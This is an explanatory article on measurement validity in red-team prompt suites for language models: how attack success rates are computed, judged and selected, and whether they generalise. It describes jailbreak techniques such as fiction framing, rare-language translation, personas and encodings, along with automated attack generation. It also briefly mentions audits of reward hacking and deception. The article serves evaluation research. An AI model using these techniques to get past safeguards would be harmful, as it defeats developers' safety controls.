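# Whether red-team prompt suites test a model's generalisation beyond the specific prompts

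## What a prompt suite is, and four claims its score may be used to support

A red-team prompt suite is a fixed collection of test prompts, run on an AI language model and scored as a whole to measure how often the model does something its developer wants it to refuse. It is named after the red team, a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities and ways to misuse it. Red teaming traditionally produced descriptions of weaknesses, but according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), testers increasingly use it to produce numbers, which people cite as evidence that one model is safer than another or that a fix has worked. Suites vary widely in size. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues), an attempt at a standard set of safety tests, combined five existing collections, one with 100 unsafe prompts and another with 38,961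 recorded attacks.

Attackers will write their own prompts, and a developer or regulator wants to know how the model will respond to them. The particular prompts in a suite are of interest only as evidence about that.

### From a request to a score

The raw material of a suite is the request, the harmful thing a prompt asks for before any attempt to disguise it, such as help with stealing login details. Models with safety training refuse many plain requests, so the builder of the suite applies an attack technique, which is a way of rewording or framing the request so that a model is more likely to comply. Setting the request inside a piece of fiction is one technique, and translating it into a language that is rare in training data is another. The tester sends the finished prompt to the model and records the response. A judge, who may be a person or another model, then decides whether the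 response counts as a failure. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as having produced the unwanted behaviour. (The word "success" takes the attacker's side: a high rate is bad news for the model.)

A hypothetical suite has 50 requests. The builder applies each of 10 techniques separately to every request, which gives 500 prompts. The model answers each prompt once, and the judge finds 40 failures.

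attack success rate = 40 / (50 × 10) = 8%

Real suites have a similar structure. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, started from 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and implemented twelve attacks, all from known classes. They treat the kind of harm and the kind of attack as separate dimensions, since the same technique can be used with any request. Across eight open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), the rate of unsafe responses was 11.08% for the plain requests and 18.65% for those disguised by an attack.

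People who report an attack success rate do not always divide the same quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many published rates are the share of requests for which at least one of several attempts worked. By that method, the 40 failures in the invented suite could give any figure from 8%, if they all fall on four requests, to 80%, if they fall on 40 different ones. Extra attempts raise the figure even though the model stays the same. A prompt's elicitation probability, *p*, is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once. The chance of at least one failure in *K* independent answers is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) works through the case *p* = 0.01, where 90 attempts raise the chance from 1% to about 60%.

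The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attack methods on three small open-weight models and scored the results in three ways. Translation into rare languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers read 50 selected responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which involved no refusal phrase but gave an attacker no help.

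### A published result, and what it tempts a reader to conclude

Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for AI developers and public bodies, ran a suite on cyber misuse in September 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reported the results that November. People wrote the 1,849 prompts, each a single message with no follow-up. The prompts cover eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the responses and marked a violation when a response was oriented towards attack rather than defence and was specific enough to act on.

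Of the six models tested, the leading open-weight model did worst, with violations on 44% of the prompts, or roughly 810. The closed frontier models (top models whose developers keep the parameters private) all stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or at most 18 violations each.

The gap between 44% and 1% is too large to put down to chance in the choice of prompts, but it doesn't show that the two best models are safe in the hands of a would-be hacker or that the open-weight one is unsafe. Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model the way attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs code, and a set of single messages doesn't test that use. They also write that open-weight models answer much of what frontier models refuse, and that an attacker will turn to the more permissive model. Those claims go somewhat beyond the prompts, though they may well be right.

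Scale AI's descriptions of two other suites present a count of violations as a trait of the model. *Adversarial Robustness*, a retired ranking based on 1,000 human-written prompts, describes models with fewer violations as "more robust against adversarial actors". The company says the risk score in *Fortress*, its suite on national security and public safety, measures a model's "propensity" to generate potentially harmful content. Robustness and propensity, if a model has them, are properties of the model, whereas a violation rate also depends on the list of prompts, the judge and the settings under which the model ran.

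### Four claims

Four different statements can hide behind a single score. For the invented suite they are:

1. The descriptive claim: the model fails on these 500 prompts at a rate of 8%.
2. The same-kinds claim: it would fail at a similar rate on further prompts of the same kinds.
3. The new-kinds claim: it would fail at a similar rate on attacks of new kinds.
4. The disposition claim: it behaves this way in real use because of a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across a range of situations.

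The descriptive claim needs only an accurate record and a competent judge. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it with the raw result of a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one, those are facts about the people in the trial. Anyone who calls the new treatment better is inferring that the result holds for patients outside the trial, and judging that three-year survival is the right thing to measure.

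The same-kinds claim assumes that the developer did not train the model on the 500 prompts, and that they are a fair and sufficiently large sample of the target population, which is every prompt the tester wants to draw a conclusion about. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives similar conditions for generalising from any benchmark: test data independent of the model, random and independent sampling, and enough data. How precise the 8% is as an estimate depends on how closely related the prompts are. Red-team suites rarely meet the sampling condition literally, because no one has a list of all possible attack prompts to draw from. MLCommons took its attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, which is a reasonable way to find good attacks but does not produce a random sample.

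Even a careful attempt to draw the same kind of sample twice can shift a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, by following the original collection procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. If red-team suites work the same way, the order of the models in Scale's test deserves more trust than the 44% figure. That is far from certain, because attackers, unlike photographs, adapt to a model's defences.

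The new-kinds claim assumes that the model's answer depends on what the prompt asks for, and hardly at all on the form of the attack. A larger suite built from the same techniques may not help test this assumption. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. It fits equally well the odd hypothesis that emeralds are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses differ only in what they predict about emeralds no one has examined yet. For a prompt suite, the rival hypotheses are much less odd. "The model refuses harmful requests" and "the model refuses prompts that resemble well-known attacks" can predict the same verdict on every prompt in the suite but opposite verdicts on an attack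 with an unfamiliar form.

The MLCommons results give some reason to take the second hypothesis seriously. Three of the five larger models produced fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, including genuine robustness, errors by the judge and a failure to understand the disguised prompt. Another is that the models reacted to recognisable features of the attack rather than to its harmful content. Such a model would score well on known techniques, but its score would poorly predict its behaviour under a technique it did not recognise.

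The disposition claim assumes that the model acts in real use as it does under test, in situations comparable to the tested ones, and that the result comes from a stable tendency rather than some feature of the prompts or the set-up. Reynolds notes that the same score may give substantial support to a prediction about further items from a template and very little to a prediction about open-ended professional work. He also warns that sound studies of separate steps do not automatically combine into a sound argument, because the second study may start from something other than what the first reached a conclusion about. For instance, a suite might test a bare model, while a study of real use observes a product that combines the model with a search tool and a content filter. Both studies can be right about what they examined without showing that the bare model's results carry over to the product.

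### Why one failure and no failures are unlike as evidence

A failure that the tester can reproduce proves that the behaviour can occur. If a model gives working attack code in answer to a prompt, and does so again when the tester repeats the prompt, then it can produce such code and at least sometimes will, however often it refuses other prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming a kind of "existence proof". It requires no assumption about sampling, but the failure must be real, so someone has to read the response. A reader would have rejected the 31 back-translations.

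A pass is much weaker evidence. A model that refused every prompt in a suite and complied with everything else would have the same record on the suite as a thoroughly careful model. Ruling out such a model requires an assumption that connects the prompts in the suite with those outside it. A single pass does not even show that the model will refuse the same prompt next time, since models usually choose their words with some randomness. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model. In their main test, the strictest of the three judges on these answers counted no successful attacks.

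Neither did the other two. When the researchers asked for 100 answers to each request, still without disguising it, the language-model judge counted a success on half of the requests. The exact figure is uncertain, because some of the answers were incoherent and picking the worst of 100 gives the judge more chances to err. Still, a refusal on the first attempt was clearly weak evidence that the model would keep refusing.

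Other writers describe the same asymmetry more generally. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a failure by red-teamers to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, since bugs often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources.

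Some testers build the asymmetry into their pass criteria. *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, from CBS News, describes a benchmark in which the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and three in five failed. A model fails if it gives even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, whatever its average score, or if that average is below 90 out of 100.

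Whether a failure or a clean result is stronger evidence depends on the question. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, distinguishes whether a model can produce a harmful output at all from how often it does. A reproduced failure is strong evidence that the model can, while a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't, however many prompts the suite contains. But a clean result can be the stronger evidence about how often the model fails. Suppose a tester runs 520 prompts to find out whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. A 1% rate would produce about five failures on average, so seeing none would be surprising, and Kaur calculates that the clean result carries about 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure would. The calculation treats the 520 prompts as roughly independent draws at a fixed failure rate, so it depends on the same sampling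 assumption as the same-kinds claim.

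## Generating the prompts

There is no list of all possible attacks to draw from, so in practice the builder of a suite samples from whatever the method of writing prompts tends to produce. The builder can record who or what wrote the prompts, what the writers could see while they worked, and which prompts the builder discarded. These facts often matter more than the number of prompts when deciding what can be concluded from a score.

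### Experts writing by hand

Ten full-time red teamers wrote the 1,000 prompts in Scale AI's retired set. The company chose the red teamers after three rounds of interviews, looking for creativity and different styles of attack. Their backgrounds ranged from chemistry to music education. They worked from a list of harms and tactics, and each prompt was a single message, with an average length of 290 characters. Some prompts were simple requests, while others used fiction or an appeal to authority.

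The company tried to write and select the prompts without involving the models it planned to rank. Writers produced 91.5% of the prompts from scratch, without targeting a particular model. A member of the safety team who had written none of the prompts and seen no model's responses then chose which ones to keep. So for most of the set, nobody kept a prompt because it had worked on a model.

Specific models still had some influence on the prompts, because the red teamers who wrote them had practised mostly on Llama-2-13B-Chat, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Scale AI notes that this could bias the results either way. Developers may have trained those models on the red teamers' past attacks, which would strengthen their defences, or the red teamers may have learned the models' weak points. The finished prompts resemble the first attempts of a few skilled, well-trained people. A real attacker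 who gets a refusal will usually try something else, and a set of single messages doesn't include that second attempt.

### Public competitions

Competitions do record the later tries. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI models' safety test results from the testing company Gray Swan, takes its attacks from open contests in which people try to break anonymised models for prize money. These contests produce a very large number of messages, a small fraction of which worked.

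The contest of 16 to 27 November 2026 drew 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of attempts. About a quarter of the participants achieved at least one break. The success rate per attempt varied between 0.3% for the hardest model to break and 11.4% for the easiest.

These rates depend on the participants as well as the models. They mix beginners' first attempts with experts' hundredth, and a participant who finds a trick that works can keep using it. In an earlier contest, which Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK government's AI Security Institute, participants broke the models 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. That contest had different models, forbidden behaviours and participants, so the fall from 3.4% to 2.8% is not evidence that models have become safer.

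A suite built from a contest's successful attacks is narrower, since it contains the best attacks that determined people found against the models available at the time. According to *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), 15% to 50% of such attacks also work on other models. NIST, the US standards agency, analysed a competition held with Gray Swan and found that attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A suite of attacks that beat a weak model may therefore be nearly useless for testing a robust one.

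### Language models as writers

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022) was an early attempt to generate test prompts without human writers. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. This method needs only an instruction to write questions, and it can produce as many as the tester has the compute to run. The questions resemble what the question-writing model tends to write, which may differ from what users ask or attackers try. The researchers also rewarded the model for questions that drew offensive answers. This produced more failures but less varied questions, because a search that rewards only success tends to return many versions of the same successful attack.

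*Rainbow Teaming*, which Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, rewards variety as well. It keeps a grid with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. Each cell holds one prompt, the best so far for that combination. The search then repeats a cycle:

1. Take a prompt from the grid and choose a cell to aim for, such as fraud combined with role play.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell.
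3. Send the new prompt to the target model, and have a judge compare the response with the one that the cell's current prompt drew.
4. If the new response is more harmful, put the new prompt in the cell. Otherwise discard it.

The search keeps the best prompt for each combination of harm and style, so a strong prompt about fraud can't replace a weaker one about weapons. With ten harms and ten styles, it ends with up to 100 prompts. This is a good way to map a model's weaknesses, but the resulting set doesn't resemble any population of attackers. Every combination counts once, however rare it is in practice, and the search kept each prompt because it worked better than the alternatives against one particular model. The result also depends on how the builder defined the categories, a problem that recurs whenever someone sorts prompts into families.

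### Agents that build whole scenarios

A newer kind of tool generates entire conversations. *Petri* (2025) describes one that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025. The user writes a seed instruction, which is a short, plain-language description of a situation to set up. An auditor model then plays the user, invents any tools and files the situation needs, and talks to the target model over many turns. If the target refuses, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript.

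Petri can also produce ordinary attack prompts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a seed that has the auditor send one clearly harmful request in disguise. The judge gives 1 for a clear refusal and 8 to 10 for concrete, usable help. The auditor invents a new disguise on each run, so two models tested with the same seed get different prompts. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the test, but it also makes the scores harder to compare.

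The population here is a list of seeds, as one auditor model interprets them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) lengthened the list to 181 seeds and warned that absolute scores depend on how many of them could plausibly bring out the behaviour being tested, a number it called "largely arbitrary". Suppose 20 of the 181 seeds give a model an occasion to deceive, and it deceives each time, for a rate of 11% of conversations. Adding 20 more such seeds would raise the rate to 20% with no change in the model. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) borrowed the list and changed it again, dropping 32 seeds, some because they triggered content filters, and drawing 50 at random from the remaining 149.

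The third version followed in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). It separates the auditor from the target, so users can adjust each independently. According to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish can run the test with the model's real system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the software that surrounds the model in real use. Anthropic also handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

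Bloom, a companion tool, starts from a description of a behaviour instead of a situation. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. One agent works out what the description means and how the behaviour might appear, another writes scenarios meant to bring it out, a third plays them through with the target, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a rebuilt version that runs on Petri, also lets the builder request variations of each scenario. Five scenarios with two variations each make 15 tests, but a scenario and its variations are hardly independent of each other.

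To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways, then ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its ordinary counterpart. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as much as the altered one. The team also scored 40 transcripts by hand. The best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, although they had refined the judge's instructions partly on that model's mistakes.

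Both checks are good evidence that a higher Bloom score means more of the behaviour, but neither shows that a model scoring 30% misbehaves 30% of the time in any setting outside Bloom. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises because nobody knows the true rate to compare with. The choice of agent can also change the scores considerably. In their results, one planted trait raised the average score by about 1 point when GPT-5 played through the scenarios, compared with about 6 points with the other agents.

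Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, varied only the reading material available to Petri's auditor. They tested coding agents for reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task, and ran about 20 conversations for each combination of auditor, target and material. When the auditor had a real codebase, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of models and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairs scored near the bottom of the scale with or without it. When the auditor had records of the target's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark, the score rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise also appeared when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract.

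Neither resource had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours they tested, so this instability may not be general. Where it does occur, it is hard to say which score is better. Anthropic found that access to real codebases, tools and system prompts made reward-hacking audits look considerably more like real use. In the two pairs where the codebase lowered the score in Slater and colleagues' test, the judges also rated the scenarios as more realistic. The target may have cheated less because the scenarios were less contrived, or because the auditor had less freedom to invent ones that encouraged cheating.

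### Jailbreak Distillation

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, combine automated attacks with a fixed suite. They started with 200 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection, and four small open-weight models, which they call development models. They used four published attack algorithms to turn each request into disguised prompts aimed at these models. One algorithm has a language model keep revising a prompt until it works. All the resulting prompts went into a pool of candidates.

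The researchers then counted how many of the four development models each candidate broke, and kept the 500 with the highest counts. They also tried rules that spread the selection across the requests, and drew 500 at random for comparison. Finally, they ran each set on ten models that had not been used to build it.

| How the 500 prompts were chosen | Average attack success rate | Pairs of models told apart | Requests covered |
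|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Most development models broken | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |
| Best prompt for each request, then most models broken | 80.3% | 75.6% | 100% |

(Two models count as "told apart" when the 95% confidence intervals around their rates do not overlap.)

The undisguised HarmBench requests succeeded only 18.4% of the time. Selection on four small models therefore produced prompts that also worked on larger, newer and proprietary ones. In a wider test, each of 13 models, including reasoning models and models specialised for medicine or code, failed on more than 60% of the prompts. A multi-turn version showed a similar gain, from 46.0% with a random draw to 77.5% with selection.

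One exception was a Llama 3 model with "circuit breakers", a defence that acts on the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. It failed on only 7.0%. This model was not among the 13, but it was one of the ten in the main comparison, so the other nine must have averaged about 90%. The claim that the suite carries over to new models is therefore well supported for most models of that time but doubtful for models with a different sort of defence. A low score might mean that such a model is robust, or only that none of the four algorithms had been used to search for its weak points.

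Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the suite was unfair to models related to the development models. When they rebuilt it without the two Llama models, the rate for a much larger Llama model moved only from 93.8% to 93.6%. When they rebuilt it without any of the original 500 prompts, the ten models ranked in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order. This supports a modest form of the same-kinds claim, that fresh prompts from the same generator roughly preserve the ranking, much as the rebuilt ImageNet did.

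However, the main test held out models, not methods of attack. The 81.8% success rate on unfamiliar models therefore measures how well the prompts generalise across models. It does not establish whether one model's score generalises across prompts.

### What selection does to a score

Keeping only the prompts that work changes what the score means. A hypothetical builder tries each of 1,000 candidate prompts once on model A. Unknown to the builder, 200 of the prompts are strong and elicit a failure 40% of the time, while the other 800 are weak and elicit one 2.5% of the time. On average, 80 strong prompts and 20 weak ones succeed, so model A's failure rate over the whole pool is 10%.

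The builder keeps the 100 prompts that succeeded. A's failure rate on the run used to choose them is 100% by construction. On a fresh run, the strong prompts produce 32 failures and the weak ones 0.5, for a rate of 32.5%. The rate falls because some of the kept prompts succeeded only by chance the first time. The remaining gap between 32.5% and the pool's 10% would persist over any number of repeat runs, because strong prompts make up four-fifths of the kept set but only a fifth of the pool.

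The developer then trains a successor, model B, to refuse the 100 kept prompts, and its failure rate on them drops to 2%. If the training has no effect on the other 900 prompts, of which 120 are strong, model B fails on 2 + 48 + 19.5 = 69.5 of the 1,000 prompts, or about 7%.

| | Failure rate on the 100 kept prompts | Failure rate on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, fresh run | 32.5% | 10% |
| Model B, trained against the kept prompts | 2% | 7% |

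The suite overstates A's failure rate and understates B's, each by a factor of more than three. Comparing the two scores gives a sixteenfold improvement, but the true rate over the pool has fallen by less than a third. The example is harsh, because real training usually helps at least a little with prompts that resemble those in the training data. To measure how much it helps, a builder has to use prompts that the developer did not train on.

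Selection also distorts comparisons between developers. Suppose a third model, C, also fails on 10% of the pool, but its weaknesses are unrelated to A's. Its expected failure rate on the kept prompts is still 10%, so it looks three times as safe as A. In practice, models share many weaknesses, which narrows the gap. The Llama check suggests that selecting prompts on several models at once can make the bias quite small for related models, although the check did not include the development models.

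In Zhang and colleagues' results on ten new models, the top-ranked set's success rate was 28.7 points higher than the random draw's 53.1%. Luck on the four development models cannot carry over to new ones, so most of that gap must come from prompts that really are stronger. Even the 53.1% does not estimate how often a casual attacker would succeed, because the algorithms had already shaped the prompts in the pool to break models.

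Private test items, which Gray Swan uses, prevent a developer from training on the exact prompts, but the developer can still learn the same technique elsewhere and train against it. That would make the model safer, but it would also make the old suite less informative about the techniques that attackers turn to next.

### Finding failures or estimating how common they are

A builder has to decide early whether the suite is meant to find failures or to estimate how common they are. To find failures, it makes sense to watch how the target model responds, follow up on promising leads and keep the prompts that work. To estimate how common failures are, the builder should fix the method of generation before seeing any response from the models under test, and keep the prompts that don't cause failures, since their share is part of what the score is meant to measure. If the suite is meant to represent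 ordinary use, recorded conversations are a better source than invented attacks.

Gupta and colleagues divide their own tools this way, with Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how widespread it is. Their roles overlap, because Bloom's scenario writer also tries to elicit the behaviour, and the agent that plays out the scenario may stop as soon as it succeeds. The resulting rate can help compare models under the same settings, but it applies to scenarios built to produce misbehaviour.

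One pool of candidates can serve both jobs if the builder reports the results separately. A random draw gives an estimate for the pool, and the strongest prompts go to the people fixing the model. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the random draw also distinguished models better, because prompts that break nearly every model show little difference between them.

Random sampling is less useful for testing a very robust model. In Gray Swan's November contest, 0.3% of attempts to break the most robust model succeeded. At that rate, 500 random prompts would produce one or two failures, which is enough to suggest that the rate is low but far too few to show where the model is weak. A builder who needs to find those weaknesses has little choice but to search for failures, and can't then use the search's success rate to estimate how common failures are.

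## Grouping prompts by shared features

A tester who wants to draw a conclusion about prompts outside a suite has to specify what kind of prompt the conclusion covers. One way to do this is to define prompt families, which are groups of prompts that share a feature, such as the request, the technique or the language. The choice of families also determines what a builder can count as covered and what a tester can hold out from development to test generalisation later.

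### Two versions of the same 8%

The invented suite of 50 requests and 10 techniques produced 40 failures in 500 prompts. In one version of that result, every technique fails on 4 of the 50 requests. In another, a single technique fails on 40 of them and the other nine never fail. (A technique "fails" here when the model does, by giving the unwanted response.)

| | Failures spread evenly | Failures in one technique |
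|---|---|---|
| Failures per technique | 4 of 50 for all ten | 40 of 50 for one, 0 for nine |
| Attack success rate | 8% | 8% |
| Rate after a repair that fully stops the worst technique | 7.2% | 0% |
| Rough guess for an eleventh technique | About 4 failures in 50 | Probably close to 0, with perhaps a one-in-ten chance of about 40 |

The concentrated version suggests a gap tied to one form of prompt, such as a language that the safety training hardly covered. The developer can train against that technique or filter it out, and the score drops to zero. An eleventh technique could expose an equally large gap, so the margin of error for new techniques is much wider than in the even version.

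When the failures are spread evenly across techniques, the choice of technique seems to matter little, and the builder should look at the requests instead. If the same four requests fail every time, the model probably doesn't treat them as harmful and might well answer them even if they were undisguised. The fix should then address the subject matter of those requests. If the failures fall on 40 different requests, they may come from particular pairings of request and technique, or from randomness in the model's answers. Running the suite again would help distinguish the two.

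### Grouping by type of harm

Most suites group requests by the harm they could cause. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to summarise the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies, then used the summary to write requests by hand. The final set has 510 requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation, harassment and a leftover category called "General Harm". A leftover category is a warning sign in any scheme because its prompts may have little in common, so its failure rate predicts little about a new prompt.

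In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) divided the subject much more finely, into 44 categories with ten requests each. They pooled the categories of ten earlier collections, split up the vague ones, and had GPT-4 sort the existing prompts into the resulting categories. Four of the researchers then read every prompt that GPT-4 had marked as "Others" and decided whether it called for a new category. They repeated the sorting and review until all four agreed that nothing needed changing. The sorting also showed that the earlier collections together had less than a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud, so a pooled failure rate gave fraud more than three times the weight of self-harm.

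The number of categories is a compromise. With ten requests in a category, one failure changes the category's failure rate by 10 percentage points. HarmBench averages about 73 requests per category, so its rates are steadier, but each covers a wider mix of subjects.

Grouping prompts into narrow categories helps to separate a model's weaknesses from its developer's policies. Most of the 56 models Xie and colleagues tested were willing to give legal advice, whereas Gemini-1.5-Flash refused every such request. Developers may disagree about whether a model should answer these requests, and counting every answer as a failure favours the view that it should not.

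To check the labels, a builder can have several people or models sort the same prompts independently. Labellers will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one category is very common, so researchers often report a kappa statistic, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much labellers agree beyond chance. If they agree 80% of the time and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) used six language models to sort prompts about cyberattacks. Kappa was at least 0.60 for narrow categories such as password cracking, but only 0.37 for malware, which overlaps in meaning with other categories.

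Labellers can agree with one another and still be wrong, so checking only their agreement can miss errors. Attacks by USB device were one of the narrow categories on which the six models agreed well. Two human annotators agreed on the category for 97.2% of these prompts, but the models' majority label never matched either annotator's.

### Grouping by attack technique

Techniques are harder to sort than harms, because attackers keep inventing new ones and often combine them. Maple and colleagues used a scheme from an earlier stage of the MLCommons project. The scheme classifies single-message attacks by how they get past a model's safeguards, using four families, eight categories and 17 subcategories. Each attack goes into exactly one subcategory, according to its dominant mechanism.

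This rule makes coverage easy to check. The benchmark's 12 attacks include at least one from each of the 8 categories, but they can cover at most 12 of the 17 subcategories. The researchers excluded one attack from the reported results because of a limitation in the automated judge, leaving 11 attacks.

A single label works well for attacks that a builder implements one at a time, but real users mix techniques freely. The researchers behind *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) looked for techniques in two large logs of conversations between people and chatbots:

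1. They collected about 16,850 prompts from conversations that a moderation tool had flagged, keeping only those that drew a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model.
2. They read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 techniques by hand.
3. They had GPT-4 go through the whole set and mark every technique it found, with a definition for each new one.
4. They merged techniques whose definitions had similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

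GPT-4 marked 105,438 uses of a technique, about six per prompt, and the researchers merged these into 5,688 clusters. They merged uses by comparing definitions, because GPT-4 had sometimes given the same technique very different names. They set the similarity threshold for merging at 0.75, and a stricter one would have left more clusters. Earlier research had not systematically described some of the techniques, such as hiding a harmful request in humour.

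One log produced 2,526 clusters on its own and the other 3,903. If the three counts are comparable, only about 740 clusters appeared in both logs, so a third log would probably have added many new ones. Some clusters may be near-duplicates that were not similar enough to meet the threshold for merging, which would exaggerate the variety. But a scheme with 17 subcategories, or with 35 techniques gathered from a morning's reading, is still very unlikely to cover everything that users try.

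Broad families can group together prompts that succeed at very different rates. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports on a red-teaming challenge whose organisers sorted the attacks into seven families. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of the dialogues. Success rates ranged only from 9.4% to 17.2% across the families. If rates differ much more within a family than between families, the labels don't capture the features that affect the model's responses, and the suite's builder should try splitting the largest family first.

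### Grouping by structure

Language, number of turns and format are easier to label, since a program can usually identify them from the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues gave each HarmBench request a second label of this sort, dividing the set into 200 standard requests that stand alone, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of context and 110 that come with an image.

Prompts in a group can share more than one feature. The copyright requests share a type of harm, a form and a special judge that checks for copied text, so an unusual failure rate could come from any of these.

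Xie and colleagues separated the features by rewriting each of their 440 requests in 20 ways, which gave 8,800 further prompts. The rewrites include slang, technical terms, persuasion, simple encodings and translations into five languages. Since the underlying request stays the same, a tester can compare each rewrite directly with the original.

Technical terms made all eight models in this comparison more compliant, by 8 to 19 percentage points. Other changes made some models more compliant and others less. Translation into Malayalam raised the compliance of Gemma-7b, a small open-weight model, from 18% to 73%, but lowered that of the similarly small Mistral-7b from 67% to 9%. Mistral struggled with less common languages, so its drop probably reflects confusion more than caution.

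Even a single model can respond inconsistently to prompts in the same structural family. GPT-4o complied more often with two of the four encodings, by 12 and 16 points, and less often with the other two, by 20 and 30. An average for "encoded prompts" would hide this, and a builder who had tested only one encoding could have concluded either that encoding gets past the model's refusals or that it is harmless. These models are now old, but any family whose members move the score in different directions is too broad to generalise over.

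### Crossing techniques with requests

A suite that applies every technique to every request has a crossed design. Its results form a grid with a row for each request and a column for each technique. The grid lets a tester separate the strength of a technique from the model's willingness to answer a request. In the simplest analysis:

expected failure rate = overall average + effect of the technique + effect of the request

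Suppose a model fails on 20% of all prompts, on 30% of those that use a certain technique, and on 25% of those that contain a certain request. The technique adds 10 points and the request adds 5, so the expected failure rate for a prompt that combines them is 35%. If the model fails in 90% of repeated attempts at that prompt, the other 55 points come from the particular combination.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) uses a crossed design to study why a prompt that breaks one model often breaks another. The researchers applied each of 33 techniques to each of 313 requests, which made 10,329 prompts. They then collected ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models, or about 2 million responses in total.

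This transfer could be predicted in part from how strongly the prompt worked on the first model and how similar the two models' internal representations of harmless prompts were. To test whether similarity was a cause, the researchers took three pairs of models and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. In one pair, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, prompts that worked on the imitator then worked more often on the model it had imitated, although the imitator had not been trained on any of that model's answers to harmful requests.

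The type of technique also mattered, with attacks that give the model a persona transferring far more often than cipher attacks. The researchers suggest that natural-language attacks exploit representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model. Models' split reactions to encodings in SORRY-Bench fit this explanation. The explanation gives a builder some reason to expect persona results to carry over to a new model, but much less reason to expect cipher results to do so. It doesn't establish whether a model that fails on personas will also fail on another technique.

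### Automatic clustering of the text

A builder can let an algorithm find the groups instead of starting from a list. The builder computes an embedding for each prompt, runs the algorithm to group prompts with similar embeddings, and reads a few from each group to name it. The builder still has to make some choices, including the embedding model and either the number of groups or the distance at which two groups merge.

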